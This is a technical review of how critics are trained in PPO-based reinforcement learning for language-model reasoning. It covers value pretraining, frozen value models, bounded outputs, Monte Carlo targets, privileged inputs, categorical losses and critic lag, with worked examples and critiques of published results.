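Explained variance is 1 when a critic predicts every reward perfectly and 0 when its prediction is constant. The critic started at −32, so the variance of its errors was 33 times the variance of the rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, its errors had a standard deviation of up to 2.9.

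### The position-bias diagnosis

Yuan and colleagues found that plain PPO failed on competition mathematics in their VC-PPO experiments. Responses became much shorter and accuracy fell as soon as training started. They used what they describe as a common setup, with $\lambda = 0.95$ and a critic that starts as a reward model.

The verifier checks only the final answer, so it should not favor any length. The KL penalty was zero, which left the advantages as the only remaining cause. They plotted advantages against token position and found that earlier tokens had more positive advantages. They attribute this to the reward model, which was trained to score text only at its final token and so gives incomplete text a low score, and a lower one the less complete it is. A critic initialized as a copy of the reward model therefore predicts values that rise along every response, good or bad. Each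 rise is a positive temporal-difference residual. GAE sums the residuals that follow a token, so the sum for an earlier token includes more of them.

If the predictions rise by 0.001 per token, a token followed by many others receives $0.001 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots)$, which approaches 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. A token with no later rises to add receives 0.001.

| Rises collected, including the token's own | Spurious credit at $\lambda = 0.95$ | Spurious credit at $\lambda = 1$ |
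|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 1.0 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, predictions that rise steadily over a response inflate the advantages of nearly all its tokens equally, with a drop only over the last hundred tokens or so. For advantages to decline across an entire long response, the predictions must climb faster near the beginning. Normalizing the advantages over a batch, as many PPO implementations do, subtracts their mean but keeps the gap between early and late tokens.

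Yuan and colleagues then argue that the inflated advantages make the policy favour early tokens and hence shorter responses. This is the weakest step in their argument. If every token that the policy might write at a given prefix gets the same extra 0.02, the extra credit acts as a baseline and doesn't change the policy gradient on average. It can still add noise, and PPO's clipping makes the cancellation inexact, but neither effect obviously shortens responses.

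The decision to stop offers a more direct route, which Yuan and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the reward is +1 or −1, and the model has reached an answer and can either end the response or keep checking for another 1,000 tokens. The answer is right half the time in both cases, so the true value is 0, but the copied critic predicts −0.6 because the text looks incomplete. Ending the response replaces the next prediction with the observed reward, so the ending token's average credit is 0 − (−0.6) = +0.6. Continuing gets about +0.02 at $\lambda = 0.95$, because the reward is too far away to have much effect. The update therefore favours stopping by 0.58 although both choices are equally good, and it would do so by the same amount if the extra checking raised the success rate to 80%. At $\lambda = 1$ both choices are credited with their observed reward plus 0.6, so the critic's error no longer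 favours either.

Yuan and colleagues directly observed the shorter responses and the link between position and advantage. The collapse in length no longer occurred after they pretrained the critic, which is good evidence that the critic's initial state helped cause it, but they did not test which feature of that state was responsible. They also call the shorter output the root cause of the lower accuracy, but for this they cite only a known correlation between length and performance on reasoning problems.

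Initializing the critic from the reward model does not always shorten responses. The critic in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* also began as the reward model, but the collapsed policies gave longer responses. The reward itself probably caused this, because the reward model sometimes overrated long answers that contained invented facts.

The training recipe may also have contributed. Li and colleagues found that PPO failed on long mathematical reasoning when they took between 2 and 16 update steps on each batch. The policy's randomness either collapsed or kept growing. Taking a single step on the full batch reduced both problems, and they conclude that the size and noise of the updates, rather than the critic, caused the instability. But their runs used $\lambda = 1$, so their result doesn't rule out damage from a poor critic at $\lambda = 0.95$.

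### Training the critic before the policy

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, value pretraining, delays the policy's first update until the critic has learned to predict the starting policy's results. It has three steps:

1. Sample responses continuously from a frozen policy $\pi_0$, such as the model after supervised fine-tuning, and score each one.
2. Train the critic to predict the observed reward $R$ at every prefix, which is the Monte Carlo return ($\lambda_{\text{critic}} = 1$).
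3. Stop when the loss and the explained variance level off, save the critic, and load it at the start of each reinforcement learning run.

The second step minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\sum_t \left(V(s_t) - R\right)^2\right]$$

Predicting the mean of the targets minimizes squared error. If responses with the sound opening from the earlier example succeed 70% of the time, the critic's target is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its best prediction is 0.7, the true value. The reward model's low scores for incomplete text do not affect this target. Since $\pi_0$ is frozen, the true value of each prefix stays fixed throughout pretraining.

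The loss should reach a low value and explained variance should rise, although Yuan and colleagues write that both stopping signals should reach low values. Explained variance has no universal target, because even a perfect critic cannot predict random choices that the policy has yet to make. A plateau is therefore a better stopping signal than any particular value. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the metric is useful. They scored responses with nine critic checkpoints from one run and measured how reliably each checkpoint ranked right answers above wrong ones to the same problem. This ranking ability had a correlation of 0.91 with explained variance.

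The critic's pretraining loss in VC-PPO fell quickly at first, then slowly. Yuan and colleagues call the fast drop range alignment, in which the critic's outputs move to the scale of the rewards. They call the slow decline knowledge injection, in which the critic learns which tokens help. The loss curve alone can't confirm the second description, since a critic could also lower its loss slowly by learning which problems are hard.

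They tested how much of this slower stage is useful by starting reinforcement learning from critics with different amounts of pretraining. All scores come from the policy after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with an 8,000-token context:

| Test | 50 pretraining steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, 32 attempts | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
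| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| CodeForces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

The 50-step critic did worse on every test. This fits the claim that pretraining should continue beyond the first rapid drop, although the tests measure the policy's performance, not what the critic learned. Yuan and colleagues choose 100 steps and suggest that more may cause overfitting. The evidence for overfitting is a five-point drop on AIME with a single attempt, while the other three scores barely moved. Each setting has only one score per test, all from a fixed early point in training, so the table doesn't show whether the differences last.

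With an 8,000-token context, the full VC-PPO method raised PPO's AIME score from 5.6 to 41.9. The headline gain, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares PPO at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO at 16,000. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8 at 8,000 tokens, about 30 points higher than plain PPO with its poor critic.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from pretraining. The text mentions an experiment that removes pretraining from the full method, but the reported results don't include it. The run with pretraining but without decoupled GAE scored about 24 points above plain PPO. That run probably used $\lambda = 1$ instead of plain PPO's 0.95, so the gap would combine the effects of pretraining and of removing the critic's predictions from the policy's credit. The change in response length after pretraining is therefore better evidence for it than any difference in accuracy.

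### Pretraining a critic once and freezing it

After value pretraining, the critic still learns alongside the policy. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) instead introduces decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO), which replaces both the reward model and the critic with one pretrained network, the global value model, and does not update it during policy training.

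Huang and colleagues train their critic on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answer each prompt and each answer has a score. The critic starts from the supervised model and learns an estimate $Q(\tau, s_t, a_t)$ of the final score at every token of every answer. The target for each token is the critic's own estimate at the next token, and for the last token it is the answer's score. The extra input $\tau$ is a sample of question-and-answer pairs from a policy, and should indicate whose behaviour the critic is predicting. After training, they freeze the critic and run PPO with its estimate as the credit for each token. They do not subtract the value of the prefix, although doing so would reduce noise in the gradient without changing its average.

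On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DVPO scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard and 42.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.3 and 35.0 for PPO. Both benchmarks use another language model to judge the responses. On the base version of the same model, DVPO led by 0.1 and 0.2 points, which is too small a difference to mean much without repeated runs. DVPO also needed less memory than PPO because it trains only the policy.

Huang and colleagues justify this design by claiming that training a reward model and then a critic is "informationally equivalent" to pretraining a value model on the same preference data. This is partly right, because without new preference data, the reward model's scores contain no more information about human preferences than the dataset does. But a PPO critic also learns from the current policy's fresh responses, which carry information that the dataset lacks. If the policy learns to recover from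 the sign error more often, the value of the prefix containing that error rises, even though the reward model scores each complete answer as before. Huang and colleagues say that rewards barely depend on which policy wrote the answer. That is true of finished answers, but the expected reward of an unfinished answer depends on the policy that completes it.

Their formal proof does not settle the question. It assumes that the critic derived from the reward model and the pretrained value model are both within a small error $\epsilon$ of $Q^\pi$, the true state-action value for the current policy $\pi$:

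$$|\tilde{Q} - Q^\pi| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad |Q - Q^\pi| \leq \epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |\tilde{Q} - Q| \leq 2\epsilon$$

If two estimates are both close to the same number, they are close to each other, and so are the policy gradients that use them. The proof assumes that a frozen model trained on other models' answers can stay close to $Q^\pi$ while $\pi$ changes, which is the disputed point. The appendix computes $\tilde{Q}$ by averaging over next tokens drawn from the current policy, so the reward-model route uses exactly the information that the frozen model lacks.

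The input $\tau$ is meant to supply that information, and it is included because values depend on the policy. Answers to unrelated questions can show a policy's style and general ability, but they are weak evidence of how often it recovers from a particular mistake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model may fail when the policy changes a lot, and suggest refreshing it periodically with new preference data.

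The value model also gave the better of two answers a higher score more often than PPO's critic did. With Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, the value model was right 68.1% of the time and PPO's critic 60.6%. On a different preference dataset, they were right 63.3% and 57.5% of the time. Many of the answers came from other models, which put PPO's critic at a disadvantage because it had learned to predict its own policy's results. The tests also rank complete answers by a summary of their token scores, so they do not measure whether either network predicts the value of a prefix correctly.

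DVPO's benchmark gains are evidence that a frozen value model can usefully guide training under mild conditions, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens and a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Results on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval were similar when Huang and colleagues varied the penalty between 0.01 and 0.10. But the policy update uses no observed reward, so if the value model consistently overrates a token, nothing corrects the error.

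Li and colleagues had this problem with a frozen critic that was much closer to its policy. The critic came from a PPO run on mathematics with about 560,000 verified responses, and the policy came from the same run 100 steps earlier. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic scored longer ones lower (a correlation of −0.43). When they used its raw final prediction as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning. After they corrected the scores for length on 512 verified responses and converted each score to right or wrong, the frozen critic trained the policy as well as verifier labels did. The critic had learned from verified outcomes, so a critic can favor short responses even without the reward model's low scores for unfinished text.

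### When pretraining matters

Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from critic warm-up (a period in which only the critic trains) in a controlled test on a small dataset. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, and updated the policy and critic together from the first iteration.

This does not contradict VC-PPO, because the two experiments differ in ways that should matter. The test began with $\lambda = 1$ for the policy, where the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors do less harm. The critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's, compared with twice in VC-PPO, so the critic could catch up sooner. The test also ran for 1,500 iterations, long enough to recover from a noisy start, whereas the table of pretraining steps above scores policies after only 100. Finally, it measured whether a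 model could master problems it already solved some of the time, which is less demanding than improving on hard ones.

Pretraining should help most when $\lambda$ is below 1 and responses are long, since most tokens then get their credit almost entirely from the critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, it only makes the first updates less noisy. Yuan and colleagues observed that aligning the critic first matters more when the starting policy is stronger, because a few bad updates can destroy reasoning habits learned in supervised fine-tuning. Restricting the critic's output to the range of possible rewards, as Qi and colleagues do later in their study, also reduces the need for pretraining, because it prevents the critic from making predictions far outside that range, starting from the first step.

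In their larger experiments, Qi and colleagues still warmed up the critic for 15 iterations in every method that used one, and they did not report a comparison without this warmup. Each warmup step needs a fresh batch of responses but does not train the policy, so the relative increase in sampling depends on the length of the run. Fifteen warmup steps add 1% to the sampling of a 1,500-iteration run, while 100 steps double the sampling of a 100-iteration run. Developers can spread the extra sampling over several runs by reusing the saved critic, if the runs start from the same policy.

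## The critic's training target, output range and loss

After any pretraining, the critic continues to train on each batch of responses the policy generates. Its accuracy depends partly on the target developers set for each prefix, the range of values it can output, and the loss function.

### One critic update

An update begins with the critic's current predictions for every prefix in the batch, which stay frozen as $V_{\text{old}}$ while the critic's parameters change. The target for a prefix is its old prediction plus the advantage that GAE computes with $\lambda_{\text{critic}}$:

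$$\hat{V}_t = V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\lambda_{\text{critic}}^{\,l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The critic then predicts each value again, and a gradient step reduces the mean squared error between the predictions and the targets:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{V}_t\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. With $n$ tokens left to write, the target simplifies in the same way as the policy's advantages did:

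$$\hat{V}_t = \lambda_{\text{critic}}^{\,n-1} R + (1-\lambda_{\text{critic}})\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\lambda_{\text{critic}}^{\,k-1}\,V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+k})$$

The old prediction for the prefix itself cancels. When $\lambda_{\text{critic}}$ is below 1, the old predictions for all later prefixes remain, so the critic learns partly from its own earlier output. At $\lambda_{\text{critic}} = 1$ the sum disappears and the target is the observed reward $R$ at every prefix.

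Suppose a critic predicts 0.5 everywhere and a response fails. With $\lambda_{\text{critic}} = 0.99$, the target is about 0.32 for a token with 100 tokens after it and 0.49998 for a token with 1,000 after it. Training on this failure therefore barely changes the critic's predictions for early tokens in a long response. Later batches can correct these predictions once those near the end improve, but the policy is changing in the meantime. With $\lambda_{\text{critic}} = 1$, the target is 0 for every token.

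Yuan and colleagues give a second reason to prefer 1. A bootstrapped target depends on the critic's own parameters, but the gradient step treats it as a constant. Such semi-gradient methods tend to be unstable, whereas regression on the observed reward is ordinary gradient descent. The observed reward is a noisier target because each response supplies only one outcome. But when the reward is 0 or 1, its variance is at most 0.25 regardless of the response's length, unlike the variance of accumulated rewards in games and robotics.

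Some PPO implementations, including the baseline in *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also clip the critic's loss. The usual form clips the new prediction to within $\epsilon$ of $V_{\text{old}}$, then takes the larger of the squared errors of the clipped and unclipped predictions. If the old prediction is 0.5, the target is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the gradient for that prefix is zero once the new prediction passes 0.7. This limits how far one noisy batch can move the critic, but it also makes a bad critic slower to correct. At 0.2 per batch, a critic that predicts 3 where the true value is 0.5 would need about 13 batches to correct the error.

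### When explained variance is misleading

The formula for explained variance given earlier compares the critic's predictions with observed rewards. Many developers put the critic's training target in place of the reward:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{V}_t - V_\phi(s_t))}{\text{Var}(\hat{V}_t)}$$

With a bootstrapped target, most of $\hat{V}_t$ can be the critic's own output, which the critic finds easy to predict.

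When $\lambda_{\text{critic}} = 0.99$ and the critic's prediction stays constant from a given prefix to the end of a response, the reward has a weight of only 0.0066 in the target for a token with 500 tokens after it.

| Response | Critic's prediction | Reward | Target at $\lambda_{\text{critic}} = 0.99$ | Target at $\lambda_{\text{critic}} = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.795 | 0 |
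| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.603 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.404 | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.199 | 0 |

The critic's predictions are uncorrelated with the rewards, yet their explained variance is 0.9997 against the bootstrapped targets. It is −0.2 against the rewards, so a critic that predicted 0.5 for every response would do better.

In training runs by Qi and colleagues, explained variance against a bootstrapped target quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable. It fell to a plausible level when they measured it against the observed reward. The second measurement requires nothing extra, so developers can make it even if they train the critic on bootstrapped targets.

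Explained variance is also unaffected by constant errors. Adding 0.3 to every prediction in the table would leave both numbers unchanged, since the variance of the errors stays the same.

### BPCO, one change at a time

Qi and colleagues built their recipe, BPCO (Best Practice Critic Optimization), in the same small test that showed no benefit from critic warm-up. The test trains DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, and they designed it to expose optimization failures. A sound recipe should bring the reward on such a small set close to 100%, so if a run falls short, the problem is the optimization and not the model's ability.

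The experiments started from the June 2026 version of the default PPO recipe in verl, an open-source training library. They changed one component at a time, keeping the earlier changes. Each iteration used 1,024 responses, split into four minibatches. Accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, showed whether the policy was overfitting the small training set.

| Change | Training reward | AIME 2025 accuracy |
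|---|---|---|
| Clip by change in probability, $\lambda = 1$ | Stable, where PPO's reward rose and then collapsed | Not reported |
| Lower $\lambda$ to 0.99, as a stress test | Unstable again | Not reported |
| Bound the critic's output to the reward range | Approaches 1 | Steadier |
| Train the critic on the observed reward | Steadier and faster | Steadier |
| Stop normalizing advantages | About the same | Better, with less overfitting |
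| Show the critic the reference answer | Faster and steadier | Rises faster, then peaks and declines earlier |
| Length-adaptive $\lambda_{\text{policy}}$ with $\alpha = 0.4$, without the reference answer | Faster than $\lambda = 1$, slower than 0.99 | Less decline than at 0.99 |

**Clipping.** When PPO clips the probability ratio with $\epsilon = 0.2$, its objective rewards raising a token's probability from 0.8 as far as 0.96, but from 0.001 only as far as 0.0012. DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization) replaces $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ divided by the old probability, so that every token has the same limit on its absolute change. This fixed a collapse at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline, so the critic's bias can't explain the collapse. Li and colleagues also traced instability at $\lambda = 1$ to the policy updates, but their remedy was to take fewer steps on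 each batch.

**Bounded values.** Most critics end in a linear layer, which can output any number. The expected value of a reward between 0 and 1 must itself lie between 0 and 1, yet the linear critic in this test often predicted values outside that range. Qi and colleagues squeeze the layer's output $z$ into the reward range with an arctangent. For a reward between 0 and 1, the prediction is

$$V_\phi(s_t) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}$$

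so $z = 0$ gives a value of 0.5, $z = 1$ gives 0.75 and $z = 10$ gives 0.97. For any other range, they multiply this result by the width of the range and add the lowest possible reward. The bound also limits the damage that a bad critic can do to the policy. Each advantage is a weighted average of the reward and later predictions, minus the current prediction. If all of these lie between 0 and 1, no advantage can exceed 1 in size. A critic that predicts 3 over a long stretch has no such limit when $\lambda$ is below 1.

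A sigmoid would enforce the same range, but the arctangent flattens more slowly at the extremes, so a confidently wrong critic gets a larger gradient under squared error. Both functions require a known reward range, which preference reward models lack. Even when the range is known, per-token KL penalties can push the true value below the lowest final reward.

**Monte Carlo targets.** Qi and colleagues then raised $\lambda_{\text{critic}}$ from 0.99 to 1 and left $\lambda_{\text{policy}}$ at 0.99, so this step changed only the critic's target. It tests decoupled GAE more cleanly than the ablation by Yuan and colleagues, which appears to have changed the policy's $\lambda$ instead.

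**Advantage normalization.** Qi and colleagues object to both steps of normalization, subtracting the batch mean from the advantages and dividing by their standard deviation. When the policy solves nearly every problem, its advantages should shrink towards zero, and so should the updates. Dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies the remaining noise, so that advantages of ±0.01 late in training affect the update as much as advantages of ±0.5 did at the start. Subtracting the mean can also make a small positive advantage negative, which they say discourages exploration.

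The second objection is weaker, because subtracting the same number from every advantage acts as a baseline and adds almost nothing to the gradient on average, apart from the effects of clipping. The first objection also has a complication. Wei and colleagues, who normalize advantages in their PPO runs, note that popular optimizers such as AdamW make the size of an update largely independent of the size of the gradient. With such an optimizer, smaller advantages would not by themselves lead to proportionally smaller steps. This may partly explain why the benefit was modest at larger scale.

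Qi and colleagues tested this on about 40,300 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. They began with a successful BPCO run whose critic saw the reference answers and reversed one choice at a time. Without the bound on values, the training reward improved more slowly and AIME accuracy was lower. Restoring normalization made the advantages grow during training, but less than in the small test, and performance fell only slightly. They suggest that the policy was still too far from convergence for the problem to matter much, but still recommend raw advantages as the default.

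They also trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. The comparison critic already had Monte Carlo targets and length-adaptive GAE, so BPCO differed only in its bounded values and raw advantages. BPCO reached much higher accuracy on both versions, and on one the comparison run stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps. Together, the two changes also helped beyond the small test, though these runs don't show how much each contributed.

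The order of the changes affects what we can conclude from the sequence. Bounded values and Monte Carlo targets were added while $\lambda_{\text{policy}}$ was 0.99, where critic errors directly affect the policy's updates. Both changes would probably have mattered less at $\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1$.

### Showing the critic what the policy can't see

Developers discard the critic after training, so they can give it information that the policy will never have, such as a reference answer. Using this privileged information in a baseline leaves the gradient unbiased as long as the information meets the independence condition.

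Venkatraman and colleagues justify privileged inputs with an inequality: the best possible prediction from more information has an error no larger than the best prediction from less. Writing $z$ for the extra information,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, z]\right)^2\right] \leq \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t]\right)^2\right]$$

In the common cases the two sides are equal. The prompt determines the reference answer, so a perfect critic could work it out. The other responses to the prompt also add nothing for a perfect critic, because the policy samples them independently of the one being evaluated. The extra context helps because real critics are imperfect. Qi and colleagues make this point about reference answers, and Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that extra context can help even when it adds no information in principle.

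Sudoku shows why the practical benefit can be large. To judge whether a partly filled grid can still lead to a solution, an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself. A critic that sees the solved grid only has to compare the two. Venkatraman and colleagues tested this and three other settings with a 4-billion-parameter model, always at $\lambda = 1$, so that the critic could help only by reducing noise:

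| Task | What the privileged critic saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (generated puzzles), one response per prompt | The correct answer | Similar to an ordinary critic at first, which then levelled off earlier |
| Reasoning Gym, eight responses per prompt | The correct answer | Smaller gain; both critics beat the group mean |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's input or output) | The three other responses to the prompt and their rewards | Beat the group mean, which the ordinary critic did not |
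| Sudoku, one cell per turn | The solved grid | The largest gain over an ordinary critic |

The privileged critic did best in all four settings, with two or three random seeds per setting. The CodeIO result applies most widely, because other responses to a prompt are available even when no reference answer exists.

A more accurate critic doesn't always produce a better policy. On the 40,300 problems, Qi and colleagues found that showing the critic the reference answer increased training speed, explained variance and AIME accuracy. Official solutions also helped modestly, although they existed for only about 7,300 of the problems. When a judge model scored open-ended answers against a written rubric, showing the critic the rubric raised explained variance but didn't improve the policy. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for the extra accuracy to matter. In the small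 test, privileged information made the policy overfit sooner, as expected when it learns faster on only 1,460 problems.

Wei and colleagues give all their critics privileged inputs. For command-line agents, the critic sees the target state of the system and the hidden tests that grade the task. Their comparisons of PPO with GRPO therefore use a better-informed critic than many developers use.

### Squared error, cross-entropy and categorical losses

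When the reward is 0 or 1, the critic predicts a probability, and the usual loss for a probability is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -R \log V_\phi(s_t) - (1-R)\log\left(1 - V_\phi(s_t)\right)$$

Like squared error, cross-entropy is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true success probability. However, squared error corrects a confidently wrong sigmoid critic much more slowly. Suppose the critic predicts 0.99 and the response fails. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the sigmoid's input is 0.99. For squared error it is $2 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 0.02, because the sigmoid is almost flat there.

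Wang and colleagues compared squared-error and cross-entropy losses on an 8-billion-parameter model. They froze the policy, trained one critic with each loss, and checked whether the critics predicted if the success probability rose or fell between points in a response. The squared-error critic was right 50.5% of the time and the cross-entropy critic 50.7%. Their confidence intervals overlapped, and both were close to guessing. In full training runs, however, the policy reached higher accuracy with the cross-entropy critic. A possible explanation is that cross-entropy improves the overall level of the critic's predictions, which reduces noise in the policy's updates, without helping the critic follow changes within a response.

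Categorical losses go a step further. The critic predicts probabilities for many narrow ranges of value, called bins, instead of one number. *Start Classifying* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies one such loss, HL-Gauss, to PPO for language models. The critic has 101 bins that cover −0.1 to 1.1, each about 0.012 wide. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take the target for a prefix, which is 0 or 1 here because $\lambda = 1$.
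2. Centre a narrow bell curve on it, with a standard deviation of 0.009, and give each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it. A target of 1 puts about 49% on the bin that contains 1, and 26% and 20% on its neighbours.
3. Train the critic's predicted probabilities to match these shares, using cross-entropy.
4. Multiply each bin's probability by the value at its centre and add the results. This gives a single prediction, which enters GAE as usual.

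The range extends past 0 and 1 because a curve centred on the edge of the range would lose half its mass and have almost all the rest in one bin. The larger output layer adds about 0.006% to the size of a 7-billion-parameter model and has no noticeable effect on training time.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and varied only the critic's output and loss. The first score is accuracy over 256 attempts per problem, and the second is the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts. Both are averaged over five sets of competition problems.

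| Critic | Accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9 | 38.5 |
| Two classes, right or wrong | 15.5 | 45.7 |
| 101 bins, target in one bin | 14.9 | 43.6 |
| 101 bins, target split between two bins | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| 101 bins, HL-Gauss | 18.7 | 48.1 |

HL-Gauss also beat squared error on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (17.2 against 15.3), on mathematics with a code tool (39.2 against 37.5) and on questions that require search (47.1 against 44.9). Its consistent advantage across four settings is better evidence than any single gap.

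The reason for the gain is less clear. Zhou and colleagues note that a scalar output sends a gradient back to the network in only one direction per prefix, while many outputs can combine several directions. The poor result with the target in one bin shows that a larger output layer isn't enough. They also credit smoothing, because it keeps the critic from pushing its probabilities to extremes. But with targets of only 0 or 1, the bins between the two ends receive almost no probability in any of the three versions with 101 bins. If all three used the same bins, the one-bin and two-bin targets were nearly identical, because the two-bin version puts about 92% of the target in the bin that the one-bin version uses. Their accuracy still differed by 2.7 points, almost as much as HL-Gauss gained over squared error. Widening the bell curve from 0.009 to 0.012 also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.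 Differences of this size between near-identical targets suggest that part of the gain may be variation between runs.

Direct measurements of the critics suggest that the improvement is real. Zhou and colleagues estimated the true success probability at 7,680 prefixes of AIME 2024 responses by sampling 256 continuations from each. The HL-Gauss critic had a 19% lower Brier score (the mean squared error of a probability forecast) than the squared-error critic. The gap was widest at prefixes with a success probability below 50%, where the squared-error critic overestimated the chance of success. Such overestimates give rare successes too little credit, because a success receives credit $1 - V$ at $\lambda = 1$. This may explain why the share of problems solved at least once rose more than average accuracy.

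They also report that the squared-error critic gave failures an average advantage of −0.60 and successes +0.23, while HL-Gauss gave −0.47 and +0.46, and they treat the balance as a sign of quality. But balance is correct only when half the prefixes belong to successful responses. If a critic's average prediction matches the success rate $p$, its advantages at $\lambda = 1$ average to zero over all prefixes, so the ratio of the average penalty to the average credit must be $p/(1-p)$. For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, the ratio should be 0.25. The squared-error critic's ratio of 2.6 would be right only at a success rate of 72%, so that critic was probably too optimistic, but balance shouldn't be a goal in itself.

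HL-Gauss PPO reduces the critic's distribution to its mean before using it to train the policy. *DFPO* (2026) instead has the critic predict quantiles of the reward (the levels below which given shares of outcomes fall) and computes temporal-difference residuals separately for each quantile. For a right-or-wrong reward, the mean determines the whole distribution, so predicting quantiles could matter only for rewards with more than two possible values.

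## Keeping the critic matched to a changing policy

Even with sound targets, a bounded output and a good loss, a critic learns only from responses that earlier versions of the policy wrote, while training uses it to judge the current version. The resulting error is critic lag. If $\pi_{\text{past}}$ stands for the earlier policies and $\pi$ for the current one, the critic's error at a prefix splits into two parts:

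$$V_\phi(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \underbrace{V_\phi(s) - V^{\pi_{\text{past}}}(s)}_{\text{fitting error}} + \underbrace{V^{\pi_{\text{past}}}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)}_{\text{critic lag}}$$

Better targets and losses reduce the critic's fitting error. Even a critic that fits its data perfectly lags behind the policy, and the lag grows when the policy changes faster.

Developers deliberately keep the critic one batch behind. They compute a batch's advantages before the critic trains on it, because a critic that had already trained on the responses could memorize their rewards. At $\lambda = 1$, a critic that predicted every reward in the batch exactly would make every advantage zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the batch.

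### How lag enters the advantage

Suppose the policy's success rate on a prompt has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, but the critic still predicts 0.3. At $\lambda = 1$, the first token of a successful response gets a credit of 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the first token of a failed one gets −0.3 instead of −0.6. The average credit is +0.3 instead of zero. Since the critic is only a baseline here, the error only adds noise, raising the mean squared credit from 0.24 to 0.33. The stale critic is still much better than no baseline, which would give 0.6.

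Below $\lambda = 1$, the harm depends on how the policy improved. Suppose the policy chooses between two openings with equal probability. Under the old policy, opening A succeeded with probability 0.4 and opening B with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.3. The policy then learns to carry out B properly, and B's success rate rises to 0.8 while A's stays the same. The average is now 0.6, but the critic's predictions haven't changed.

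| Opening | True value | Critic's prediction | True credit | Credit at $\lambda = 0$ | Average credit at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

At $\lambda = 0$, both credits have the wrong sign, and the policy moves away from the opening it has just learned to use. At $\lambda = 1$, both credits are 0.3 too high, but B's is still higher than A's by the correct 0.4. At intermediate values, B's credit recovers only to the extent that the later residuals, which contain the unexpected successes, are given weight at the opening. In a long response with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95, they get very little weight there.

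The same rise from 0.3 to 0.6 can be harmless. If A had always been worth 0.7 and B 0.2, and the policy had only raised its share of A from 20% to 80%, the critic would be wrong only at the prompt, where its prediction serves only as a baseline at any $\lambda$. Critic lag therefore does the most damage when the policy gets better at completing the approaches it starts.

### A higher learning rate

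The simplest remedy is to give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy. *VAPO* uses $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for the critic and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for the policy so that the critic can keep up with policy changes. Qi and colleagues started from the verl defaults, which are $10^{-5}$ for the critic and $10^{-6}$ for the policy.

This takes no extra computation, but it makes the critic's predictions noisier. Suppose the true value at some prefix rises by 0.01 per iteration, and each iteration produces one right-or-wrong outcome there. After each outcome, the critic moves a fraction $f$ of the way from its prediction to that outcome. On average, its prediction settles $0.01/f$ below the true value. Raising $f$ from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore shrinks this gap from 0.1 to 0.05, but near a success rate of 0.6 it also increases the standard deviation of the prediction from about 0.11 to about 0.16.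 A real critic generalizes across prompts, so the numbers would differ, but the trade-off remains.

The best ratio is an open question. *VAPO*'s ablations remove seven other changes one at a time but never vary the ratio, and Qi and colleagues keep the default throughout. The two recipes also differ in batch size, model and output layer, so comparing their results can't show whether a ratio of two or ten is better.

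### Single-rollout asynchronous optimization

SAO (single-rollout asynchronous optimization), a method from Hou and colleagues, samples one response per prompt and uses a critic for the baseline. The policy changes even while it is generating a response.

In synchronous training, the system generates a whole batch before it updates the policy, so processors that finish short responses wait for the longest one. An asynchronous system keeps generating and trains on whatever has finished. A long response may contain tokens from several versions of the policy, all older than the one being trained. GRPO increases this lag because it must hold a group's finished responses until the slowest arrives. With only one response per prompt, the system can train on each response immediately.

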